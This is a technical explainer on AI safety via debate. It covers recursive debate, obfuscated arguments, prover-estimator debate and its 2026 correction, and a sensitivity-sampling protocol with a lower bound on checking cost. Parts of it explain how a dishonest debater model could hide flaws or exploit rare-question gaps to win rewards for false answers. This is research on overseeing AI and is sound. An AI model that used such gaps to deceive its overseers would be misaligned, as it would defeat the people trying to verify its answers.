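2. Bob points to one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-judgeable steps that justify it.
4. Bob points to one of these, and the judge checks it.

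Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels instead of two, she would write 5,000 instead of 10¹⁵.

This fails when *D* doesn't know the answers to the questions in Alice's first 1,000 steps. She can answer them all anyway and get exactly one wrong, without knowing which. Bob doesn't know either, so he has to work through the justification of every step, a million steps in all. Obfuscated arguments are therefore possible again under the recursion, and they remove all the savings.

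Brown-Cohen explores one way to expose Alice's bluff. Bob makes up a similar question whose answer he secretly knows, and asks a fresh copy of Alice to answer it. If her argument depends on factoring large numbers, he can multiply two primes and ask for the factors. If the copy can't find them, Alice probably couldn't answer her own questions either.

This works only if Bob can produce such questions and Alice can't distinguish them from real ones. For some problems, he can't produce them. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an input that gives a chosen output. If the task is to find an input for one fixed output, making up a solved example is as hard as solving the problem. But if the output can vary between questions, Bob can pick an input first and compute its output.

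A commenter on the post asks why the copy of Alice wouldn't say that she doesn't know. The reply is that this would count against her only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and that the researchers don't know how to make that comparison precise but have a different protocol with better properties. In prover-estimator debate, which followed in 2025, Bob no longer has to say which step is wrong.

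## Answering with probabilities: prover-estimator debate

When debaters split claims recursively, Alice can win with a flawed argument if Bob cannot find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem with *prover-estimator debate*, which they published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong, and she can't do this if neither of them knows where the flaw is.

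*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer can say where. The reviewer can still give it a low chance of working. To show that this estimate is too low, the programmer would need better evidence, such as a set of tests.

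### One round

Before the first round, Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small initial reward if the result matches her answer.

Each round then starts with a claim and Bob's probability for it.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
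2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, for example that the claim is true if most of the subclaims are.
3. Bob says how likely each subclaim is to be true and how the answers depend on one another.
4. A trusted random number generator draws an answer for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities. The rule turns these answers into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
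5. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the verdict minus Bob's probability for the claim. If she said "too high", it is the negative of that, and if she said "about right", it is zero. Bob receives the negative of her reward.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.

After *d* rounds of splitting, a person judges the one remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random verdict in step 5. If the judgement depends on evidence from Alice, a copy of her that hasn't seen the debate supplies that evidence, so she can't adapt it to suit the argument.

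Step 5 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims make the verdict true 70% of the time. Alice then gains 0.5 on average if she says "too low" and loses 0.5 on average if she says "too high".

Later rounds count for more because each reward is multiplied by a weight that grows by a factor of *ρ* per round and reaches 1 at the human judgement. With *ρ* = 3 and two rounds of splitting, the weights are 1/27 for the initial reward, 1/9 and 1/3 for the two rounds, and 1 for the human judgement.

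### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, but both debaters know from the remainder test that it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these subclaims are true and one is false, but neither debater has any idea which.

Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, and adds that exactly one of them is false. Every random draw then contains one false subclaim, so the verdict is always 0, as he predicted. If he had instead treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would come out true in 35% of draws, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency with his probability of 0 for the main claim.

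Alice now picks a range. If it contains no factor, the subclaim is true and Bob's 90% is off by 1/10. If she splits the range into ten again, he gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor, which is off by 1/100 if it contains none. If each split has *q* parts, his error is about 1/*q* after one split and 1/*q*² after two. Alice can't gain more than his error when she is right.

Her average gain is smaller still. Suppose a person judges her subclaim after the first split, and she has said that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, but one time in ten the range contains the factor and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would need information about the factor's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

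### Which arguments are stable

Suppose the number really is prime, and Alice knows that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob could give the same probabilities as before, saying that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and giving each a 90% chance of being true. His verdicts are consistent, so Alice earns nothing until the human judgement. She then gains only the size of his remaining error, which is 0.00001 after five rounds of splitting.

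The argument from ranges has this weakness because it is a conjunction, meaning that its conclusion is true only if every subclaim is true. Bob can be completely wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with a number, *ρ*. Suppose the random draw for each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The step from the subclaims to the claim is *ρ-stable* if the verdict is then wrong with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors depend on one another.

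For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 600 studies support it, and 400 of them do. The verdict changes only if the number of supporting studies falls to 300, so at least 100 of the 400 must come out wrong in the same draw. If each comes out wrong with probability at most *ε*, the average number of errors among them is at most 400*ε*. Draws with 100 or more errors can therefore happen with probability at most

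400*ε* / 100 = 4*ε*

Bob can reach this limit. With probability 4*ε*, he picks 100 of the 400 supporting studies at random and says they are all wrong. He therefore calls each of the 400 wrong with probability 4*ε* × ¼ = *ε*. So *ρ* = 4 for a majority vote with two thirds in favour.

When a claim is true and its rule only counts how many subclaims are true, we divide the number of true subclaims by the number that would have to be wrong to change the verdict. The table shows the results for nine subclaims.

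| The claim is true if | True subclaims | Errors needed to change the verdict | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine are true | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| most are true | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| most are true | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| most are true | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| at least one is true | 9 | 9 | 1 |

A majority rule alone doesn't make an argument stable, because a five-to-four vote is nearly as fragile as a conjunction. Scientists who combine the results of many studies test for similar fragility by dropping each study in turn to see how much the conclusion changes.

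### The error in the 2025 version

The 2025 version of the paper used a definition of stability that did not support its proof. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen joined the three original authors for the corrected version.

Bob can state his probabilities one subclaim at a time, and each may be conditional on the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. A subclaim's marginal probability is its chance of being true, averaged over the possible earlier answers. The 2025 definition considered only cases where every conditional probability was nearly right, but the corrected one requires only that the marginal probabilities be nearly right.

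Suppose a claim is true when a majority of its nine subclaims are true, and all nine are true. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 20% chance of being false, the verdict is wrong only about 2% of the time, because five or more errors rarely happen together. But if he gives the first subclaim a 20% chance of being false and says that the other eight will have the same answer as the first, the verdict is wrong 20% of the time.

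In 80% of debates, the first answer comes out true. Alice then sees a 20% error on the first subclaim and none on the others. She never sees what Bob would have said if the first answer had been false, in which case he would have been completely wrong about the other eight subclaims. The old definition gave no guarantee against such a Bob, because it applied only if his conditional probabilities were nearly right after every possible sequence of answers. The new definition covers him. Each subclaim has a 20% marginal probability of being false, and *ρ* is 1.8, so the verdict can be wrong at most 36% of the time.

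The correction changed the main theorem considerably. In the table, *n* is the length of the question.

| | 2025 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a claim, compared with the largest error in its subclaims | at most half | at most *ρ* times |
| Growth of the weights per round | 8/*ε* | *ρ* |
| Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty | about 1/*n* | about 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ |
| Growth of Bob's circuit with the number of subclaims | 2²^*q* | 2³^*q* |

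The 2025 version argued that enough independent evidence could halve errors at every level. Under the corrected definition, *ρ* can't be below 1 for any claim whose subclaims matter, because Bob can say that they are all wrong together. So independent evidence can keep *ρ* low but can't make the errors shrink.

### Why Alice earns more by telling the truth

Suppose Alice's claim is true, six of its nine subclaims are true, and the majority rule applies. Each true subclaim rests on nine further subclaims, six of them true. Then *ρ* = 3 and *d* = 2.

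Bob lies and gives the main claim a probability of 0. To stay consistent, he must make at least two of the six true subclaims come out false in every draw. His error on these six therefore averages at least 1/3, so Alice can pick one to which he gives at most a 2/3 chance. To defend that error of 1/3 in the next round, he must be wrong by at least 1/9 about one of the subclaims below it.

Bob must eventually give up the lie or face the human judgement. The table shows what Alice gains, depending on when this happens, if Bob keeps his errors as small as he can until then.

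| What exposes Bob's error | Size of the error | Weight | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities after the first split | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Correct probabilities after the second split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| The human judgement | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |

Bob gains nothing by waiting, because the error he has to defend can shrink by a factor of at most *ρ* per round, and the weight grows by the same factor. His best strategy is to tell the truth from the start, because Alice then receives only the initial reward of 1/27.

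If Alice lies about the main claim, Bob can state a probability close to the truth, which leaves her almost no initial reward. She could then gain more only by finding errors in his probabilities. If he can prevent this too, her reward for telling the truth exceeds her reward for lying by about 1/27. In general, the difference is about 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹.

### The two theorems

Both theorems concern yes-or-no questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Each answer, whether yes or no, must have a proof that a program could check by consulting human judgement, although the proof may be too long to write out. Alice can split the check into *q* subclaims at each of *d* levels, and a fast program that everyone has agreed on combines the answers. *q* must stay the same as the questions get longer.

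Theorem 6.1 provides completeness and soundness.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, except on a fraction *γ* of questions, one of Alice's available strategies can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in the decomposition. Suppose also that, except on a fraction *γ*, each step is *ρ*-stable when the subclaims have their correct answers. Then Alice has an honest strategy that earns about 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ or more on average on at least 1 − 2*γ* of the questions, however much computation Bob uses.
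- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might choose and every *η* > 0, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to at most Pr(Alice's answer is right)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*. He can carry it out with a circuit that may call Alice's strategy at each gate. The size of the circuit grows with 2³^*q*/*η*², along with smaller factors.

The soundness half doesn't assume that Alice's argument is stable, or that anyone can answer her subclaims. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they need stability for usefulness but not for safety. Without stability, Alice still gains nothing by giving a false answer, but a true conjunction may fail to earn the reward for honesty, just as an obfuscated one does. Alice may therefore not learn to give a true answer that she can support only with such a conjunction.

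Theorem 6.2 uses these bounds to show that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first, her answer is right on all but a fraction O(*ε*) of questions. It requires both completeness assumptions to hold on all but about a fraction *η* of questions, where *η* is set to *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. The approximation must also be close enough that neither player could gain more than a small fraction of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ by changing strategy. Otherwise Alice could lie often and lose too little reward to violate the equilibrium condition.

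According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. If she can't find stable arguments with subclaims she can answer, her payoff should fall below a known threshold. But the test depends on Bob playing close to his best response. If he has learned poor probabilities, Alice could earn a high payoff with false answers.

### What the protocol leaves out

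In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the theorem but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the problem. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

Barnes notes that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. In the example of the number with two prime factors, Bob can use the remainder test to justify his low probability. But if Alice had to defend a long proof that the test works, that proof would also be a conjunction. Even if she could answer every question, Bob could spread his doubt so thinly across the steps that she earned almost nothing. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts large, fragile arguments when the debaters could quickly tell which part contained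 a flaw.

Developers could admit conjunctions by setting *ρ* as high as *q*, but the reward for honesty would then be as small as 1/*q*ᵈ⁺¹. This might be acceptable for a short argument, but with nine subclaims and ten levels, the reward would be about one 31-billionth.

Stable arguments may be more common in practice than the early debates suggested. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she also mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated examples. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language.

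In reply to another comment, Irving wrote that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must know the answers to its subclaims. Without the last condition, stability would be easy to obtain but useless. Algebraic methods can rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, but Alice may be unable to answer the new subclaims.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. If she knows which range contains the factor and he doesn't, she can choose a range that doesn't contain it and exploit his uncertainty every time. The theorem prevents this by letting Bob's circuit call her strategy. In practice, Irving suggests letting Bob read Alice's reasoning or the context she was given, but says the two models must also be similar.

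### How Bob can avoid errors that Alice could exploit

In the example with ten ranges, it was easy to see which probabilities Bob should give. The proof of soundness needs suitable probabilities for any argument Alice might make, even if nobody can work out the true answers. It uses *outcome indistinguishability*, an idea from a 2021 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't tell answers drawn from them apart from the true ones.

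A *test*, *f*, is a small program that may call Alice's strategy. It looks at a question with its subclaims, *x*, a set of answers, and Bob's probabilities, *h*(*x*), then outputs a number between −1 and 1. Let *z*\* be the true answers and *z* be answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. His probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within *δ*, if every test satisfies

|E[*f*(*x*, *z*\*, *h*(*x*))] − E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*))]| < *δ*

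where E means the average over questions and random draws.

Suppose Bob gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but only 60% of subclaims about friction are true. A test could output 1 when a subclaim is about friction and its answer is "true", and 0 otherwise. If one subclaim in ten is about friction, the test's average is 0.06 with the true answers and 0.09 with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. If *δ* is 0.01, the difference of 0.03 is large enough to reveal his mistake, and he can correct it by lowering his probability for subclaims about friction.

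Alice's reward in each round is a test, because a small program can compute it from what the debaters have said. Its average is therefore within *δ* of what it would be if the draw used the true answers. With true answers, the verdict would be the truth about the current claim, so Alice could gain only from an error in the probability Bob gave that claim in the previous round. Predicting such errors is also a test, so it earns her at most *δ* on average. In total, she gains less than 2*δ* per round.

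To construct probabilities that pass every test, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent, a method that makes repeated small corrections:

1. Start by giving all 2^*q* combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth by at least *δ*.
3. Move the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, then adjust them so that they are still between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
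4. Repeat until no such test remains.

A standard theorem limits how many corrections this can take. The limit depends on *q* and *δ*, but not on how hard the subclaims are. Bob's circuit contains the tests that the procedure found. It applies the same corrections to each new question without needing the true answers, and calls Alice's strategy when a test requires it.

But the procedure that builds the circuit does need the true answers. Step 2 uses them to check whether a test reveals a difference, and computing them may take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the procedure "cannot be run". It proves that a good strategy for Bob exists and limits its size. Similarly, we can know that a short program would print the factors of RSA-2048 without being able to write it.

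Training would have to find such a strategy by other means, using only the rewards from debates. In the comments on the post, Jacob Pfau says that the existence of a small circuit for Bob might be too weak a result to matter in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models.

The guarantee also has a gap because the tests measure only averages. If one subclaim in a thousand were about friction, Bob's mistake would change the test's average by only 0.0003, and he would have no reason to correct it. Alice could then earn rewards for wrong answers to some rare questions, even though honesty would still be her best policy overall.

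### What the guarantee costs

The protocol's main practical advantage is a larger difference in reward between honesty and lying. In ordinary recursive debate, if Alice hides one flaw and Bob picks subclaims at random, he finds it with probability 1/*q*ᵈ. The difference in reward is then of that order, and Bob catches a flaw about once every *q*ᵈ debates. In prover-estimator debate, the difference is of order 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

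With nine subclaims, six of them true, *q* is 9 and *ρ* is 3. Over ten levels, *q*¹⁰ is about 3.5 billion and *ρ*¹⁰ is 59,049. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal. If they are right, the smaller figure means far fewer debates.

However, Bob may need a lot of computation to secure it. His circuit has to represent a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers, and its size grows with 2^(3*q*), which is about 134 million for nine subclaims and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 27.

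The circuit must also be large enough for Bob to keep Alice's gains from lying below the small reward she gets for honesty. Theorem 6.2 does this by setting *η* = *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. Since the circuit grows with 1/*η*², its size includes a factor of *ρ*²ᵈ⁺². For comparison, in an exhaustive search Bob would have to check the *q*ᵈ claims at the bottom of the tree.

| Levels | Claims at the bottom of the tree, 9ᵈ | Bound on Bob's circuit, 2²⁷ × 3²ᵈ⁺² |
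|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59,049 | 7.1 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |

The bound is about 1.2 billion times the number of claims, and this ratio is the same at every depth because 3² = 9. Including the factors for *ε* and the length of the question would make the bound even larger. So in this example, the theorem doesn't show that Bob can do better than checking everything.

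The bound grows more slowly than the tree only if *ρ*² is smaller than *q*. If all nine subclaims are true, *ρ* is 1.8, and the same calculation puts the bound on Bob's circuit below exhaustive search from 20 levels onwards. But with a two-thirds majority, *ρ* approaches 4 as the number of subclaims grows, so *q* generally has to be larger, which makes 2^(3*q*) enormous. With 27 subclaims, 18 of them true, *ρ* is 3.6, and the bound falls below exhaustive search only at about 80 levels, when the tree has around 10¹¹⁴ claims at the bottom.

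In theory, 2³^*q* is a constant because *q* doesn't grow with the length of the question, so the saving outweighs it for long enough questions if *ρ* is low enough. The constant matters more in debates that could be run in practice. The bound may also be far too pessimistic, since it comes from one way of constructing Bob's strategy, and a neural network wouldn't have to list every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small the circuit could be.

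## Sampling subclaims by how much they matter, and a limit on all such protocols

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must state probabilities that Alice can't exploit, though he doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Nobody has given a practical procedure for finding such probabilities. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who all also worked on the corrected prover-estimator paper, published a protocol that gives Bob a simpler task. He picks one of Alice's subclaims at random, and is more likely to pick those that matter most to her conclusion.

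In their example, an AI system has carried out a research project in social science. Alice claims that a statistical assumption in the project is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. If she says that 66 papers do, her conclusion can be false only if she is wrong about at least 17 of them, since a majority is 50. Bob then has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of catching an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob reject an argument this fragile.

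### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote, and a limit *ρ* on how sensitive each step may be.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits her claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one. If the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the step. If it is above *ρ*, Alice loses.
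4. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. In the next round, Alice defends her answer to that subclaim.
5. After *d* rounds, a person judges the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

Alice also loses if the subclaims she proposes don't settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily tell when a split is valid, and they allow the rule to reject valid splits that are hard to check. The protocol depends on this assumption as much as on the final judgement, because otherwise Alice could pass off irrelevant subclaims as support for a false conclusion, answer them all truthfully, and never lose.

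### Sensitivity as a linear program

Bob's calculation is a linear program, a problem in which we make one sum as large or as small as possible while keeping other sums within fixed limits.

Call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the verdict. The primal program gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B of at least 0:

maximise Σ *w*_B, where for every subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1

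The dual program gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least 0:

minimise Σ *t*ᵢ, where for every sensitive block *B*, the weights of the subclaims in *B* add up to at least 1

The two programs have the same optimal value, called the *fractional block sensitivity* of the step. Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the *t*'s.

The two programs have the same optimal value, so we can confirm a sensitivity by finding weights for each program that give the same total. The table does this for three arguments with 99 subclaims.

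| Rule and Alice's answers | Smallest sensitive blocks | Block weights | Subclaim weights | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true; she says 99 are | Any one subclaim | 1 each | 1 on each of the 99 | 99 |
| Most must be true; she says 50 are | Any one of the 50 | 1 each | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 |
| Most must be true; she says 66 are | Any 17 of the 66 | Equal, adding up to 66/17 | 1/17 on each of the 66 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |

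In the last row, each of the 66 papers belongs to 17/66 of the blocks, so equal block weights that add up to 66/17 give each paper a total weight of 1. The 33 papers that Alice says don't support the assumption get no weight, because if she is wrong about them, her majority is even larger.

The programs also describe a game in which Alice chooses where to put her errors and Bob chooses where to look. If the sensitivity is *s*, Alice can use the block weights to choose a sensitive block at random so that each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/*s*. Bob can use the subclaim weights to choose where to look so that he finds an error with probability at least 1/*s*, whichever block she chose. Neither player can guarantee a better result.

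The weights are unequal when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a medicine should be approved if it is safe and most of five trials found a benefit, and Alice says that it is safe and all five did. Approval would be a mistake if she is wrong about safety or about at least three of the trials, so Bob gives safety a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of ⅓. He divides each weight by the total, 8/3, and so checks safety with probability 3/8 and each trial with probability 1/8. This gives him at least a 3/8 chance of finding an error in either case. If he chose evenly among the six subclaims, he would find an error about safety only one time in six.

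The corrected version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol requires steps to be *ρ*-stable. They prove that a step is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most *ρ*, so the two protocols work for the same arguments. But in the new protocol, Bob calculates the sensitivity from the answers Alice gives, correct or not, so a dishonest Alice has to exaggerate. If 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she could get a majority by lying about one. With *ρ* = 4, she has to claim that at least 66 do to pass the test, which means lying about 17.

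The mathematics comes from query complexity, the study of how many input bits an algorithm must read. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (2008) analysed a verifier that reads each bit with its own probability and rejects if any bit it reads differs from the expected value. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the definition of fractional block sensitivity to papers from 2013 and 2016. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing sensitive blocks together and hitting every block.

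Some results in *How to Avoid Debate* rely on a related condition, that changing a small fraction of the answers never changes the output. Its results about oracles with a certain algebraic structure don't need this condition. Li and colleagues show that equal weights are enough when the condition holds. For example, if at least 1% of the answers must change to alter the output, giving every answer the same weight keeps the sensitivity at or below 100. That approach also needs the whole computation to be fixed at the start, while Alice can choose her subclaims as the debate proceeds.

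### Why Bob can catch a false claim without knowing what is wrong

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer is false, she loses with probability at least *ρ*⁻ᵈ. The argument for one round has four steps:

1. Suppose Alice is defending a false answer. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly.
2. If she corrected all her answers in *B*, the rule would give the true answer to the claim. With the answers she gave, it gives the false one. So *B* is a sensitive block.
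3. The weights of the subclaims in *B* add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most *ρ*. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/*ρ*.
4. If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer again in the next round.

If this happens in all *d* rounds, which has probability at least (1/*ρ*)ᵈ, the person who judges the last subclaim disagrees with Alice and she loses. If she fails an earlier test, she loses sooner.

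Bob needs to know only what Alice said and how the rule combines her answers, not whether any particular answer is right. In the debates of the 2018 theorem, he had to work out which subclaim was false, and in prover-estimator debate he needed access to what Alice knew. In this protocol, the guarantee holds even if Alice is much more capable than Bob, provided people can recognise valid splits and judge the final subclaims.

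An honest Alice wins every debate if she can answer every subclaim and has an argument in which no step has a sensitivity above *ρ*. This guarantee holds for each question, without even a small fraction of exceptions.

### A debate with 6,561 possible endings

Suppose Alice splits each claim into nine subclaims, the rule is a majority vote, and she always says that six of the nine are true. If her conclusion is false, at least two of those six must be false, so the sensitivity is 6/2 = 3. After four rounds, the debate can end at any of 9⁴ = 6,561 subclaims, which are the leaves of the tree.

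If her main claim is false, Bob catches her in each debate with probability at least 1/3⁴ = 1/81. Her chance of surviving *m* separate debates is at most (80/81)ᵐ, which falls below 5% at *m* = 242, so a person judges at most 242 leaves instead of 6,561. If Bob had chosen evenly among all nine subclaims in each round, he might have caught her in only one debate in 410, and would then have needed 1,227 debates to get below 5%.

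With the same *q* and *ρ*, deeper arguments need many more debates:

| Rounds | Leaves, 9ᵈ | Chance of catching a lie per debate | Debates for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,561 | 1 in 81 | 242 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1 in 59,049 | about 177,000 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 3.5 × 10⁹ | about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |

Sampling saves a larger share of the work as the tree gets deeper, but the number of debates still grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues have in mind a depth that grows only logarithmically with the question's length, which keeps the number of debates polynomial in that length.

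Taking a majority verdict over repeated debates wouldn't work here, because a lying Alice can win 80 out of 81. The protocol therefore has to count a single loss as an overall loss, so one mistake by the judge can defeat an honest Alice. If people misjudged one leaf in a thousand, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 242 debates about 22% of the time.

### Worst cases and dominant strategies

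The table compares the new protocol with prover-estimator debate.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice says about her subclaims | Whether Bob's probability is too high or too low | Whether each is true |
| What Bob does | Gives the subclaims probabilities | Rejects the step or samples a subclaim |
| If Alice's answers are false | Her payoff is low on average over many questions | She loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ on each question |
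| Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's, so she must commit first | The same against every Alice |
| Alice's advantage from honesty | About 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ | At least 1/*ρ*ᵈ |

The average-case guarantee allowed failures on rare kinds of question, such as questions about friction in the earlier example. In the new protocol, Bob's chance of catching a lie has the same lower limit for friction as for any other subject. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, and that making this precise was an open question. The new result counts against that belief, at least for stable arguments.

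Li and colleagues also say that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice this is true even in a single debate. When she has a suitable argument, honesty always wins, so no other strategy can do better. But lying may do almost as well. In the worked example, a lie can win 80 of 81 debates, and it may win all 81 if Bob doesn't follow his instructions.

Bob's sampling is not dominant in a single debate under the usual definition. Suppose Alice always lies about the first two of her nine subclaims. Bob would catch her every time if he always picked the first, but only once in 81 debates with the recommended sampling. The sampling does have a guarantee against any strategy Alice uses, and that guarantee approaches certainty as the debates are repeated. With enough debates, no other strategy can do much better, so "dominant" describes the repeated version well, but we can infer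 little from it about the reward from one debate.

A developer who trains Alice on the results of single debates would therefore give her only a slight reason to be honest. The result would also be sensitive to errors in judging. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show in a related model that even a few wrong verdicts can lead to many wrong answers. Running hundreds of debates about each answer would give a much clearer reward, but would take hundreds of times as much computation. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing more sensitive arguments and using less computation to check them.

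### What the linear program costs

Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficient to compute but give no running time for the linear program. The dual program has a separate condition for each sensitive block. Nine subclaims give at most 511 blocks, which a computer can handle easily, but 99 subclaims could give about 6 × 10²⁹.

Bob can ignore any block that contains a smaller sensitive one. Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* uses the remaining sensitive blocks, called minimal blocks, to compute block sensitivity, the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. But when Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, there are still about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ minimal blocks.

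For a majority vote, Bob doesn't need to list them, because the 66 papers are interchangeable and a single division gives the answer. A complicated rule may have no such shortcut, and even finding out whether any change to the answers would alter the verdict can then be as hard as any problem in NP. The theory avoids this difficulty if *q* stays fixed as the questions get longer, because each program then takes a constant amount of computation. In practice, developers would need either short lists of subclaims or rules with a simple structure.

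Showing that a step is too sensitive is easier than showing that it isn't. The primal program always has an optimal solution that puts weight on at most *q* blocks, so Bob can list these blocks and their weights, and the judge can test each block with the rule and add up the weights. In the 50-of-99 case, Bob lists each of the 50 papers as its own block with a weight of 1, which shows that the sensitivity is at least 50. A judge needs a check like this because otherwise a dishonest Bob could win by calling every argument too sensitive.

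### Why about *ρ*ᵈ questions are necessary

Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can use far fewer questions if human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that we can learn about it only by asking questions.

In the proof, a single checker replaces the judge and an honest Bob. The checker sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims, may exchange any messages with her, and may choose each question based on the previous answers. These advantages only make its task easier, so if the checker needs many questions, a real debate does too.

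The idea is to construct two sets of human judgements that give opposite verdicts but are hard to tell apart. In the tree with nine subclaims per step, suppose Alice's main claim is true and exactly six of the nine subclaims are true at every step below a true claim. We can make the main claim false as follows:

1. Pick two of its six true subclaims at random and make them false.
2. To make each of those false, pick two of its own six true subclaims at random and make them false.
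3. Continue down to the leaves.

This changes 16 of the 6,561 leaf judgements. A leaf changes only if the random choices include its subclaim at all four levels, which happens with probability at most (2/6)⁴ = 1/81. If the checker asks *m* questions, the probability that any of them concerns a changed leaf is therefore at most *m*/81. If none of them does, the checker receives the same answers in both cases and must give the same verdict, although the right verdicts are opposite.

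For other rules, we choose a sensitive block at random at each step, in proportion to the optimal weights in the primal program. Each subclaim is then in the chosen block with probability at most 1/*ρ*, and each leaf changes with probability at most 1/*ρ*ᵈ. So if every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, some changed set of judgements reverses the right verdict and satisfies

|Pr(checker accepts, original judgements) − Pr(checker accepts, changed judgements)| ≤ *m*/*ρ*ᵈ

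A checker that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones at most 5% of the time makes the left side at least 0.95. In the example, the checker must ask at least 0.95 × 81 questions, or 77 after rounding up. The protocol uses 242, about three times as many, and both numbers grow with *ρ*ᵈ. Li and colleagues call the protocol "instance optimal" because the lower bound applies to each tree, not just to the hardest trees of a given size.

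The proof assumes that no two leaves contain the same question. If all nine leaves under a conjunction contain the same question, such as whether a particular thermometer was accurate, a single answer settles all nine. Real arguments often reuse evidence, so they may need fewer than *ρ*ᵈ questions. Li and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption. It replaces *ρ*ᵈ with the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree as a function of its distinct questions.

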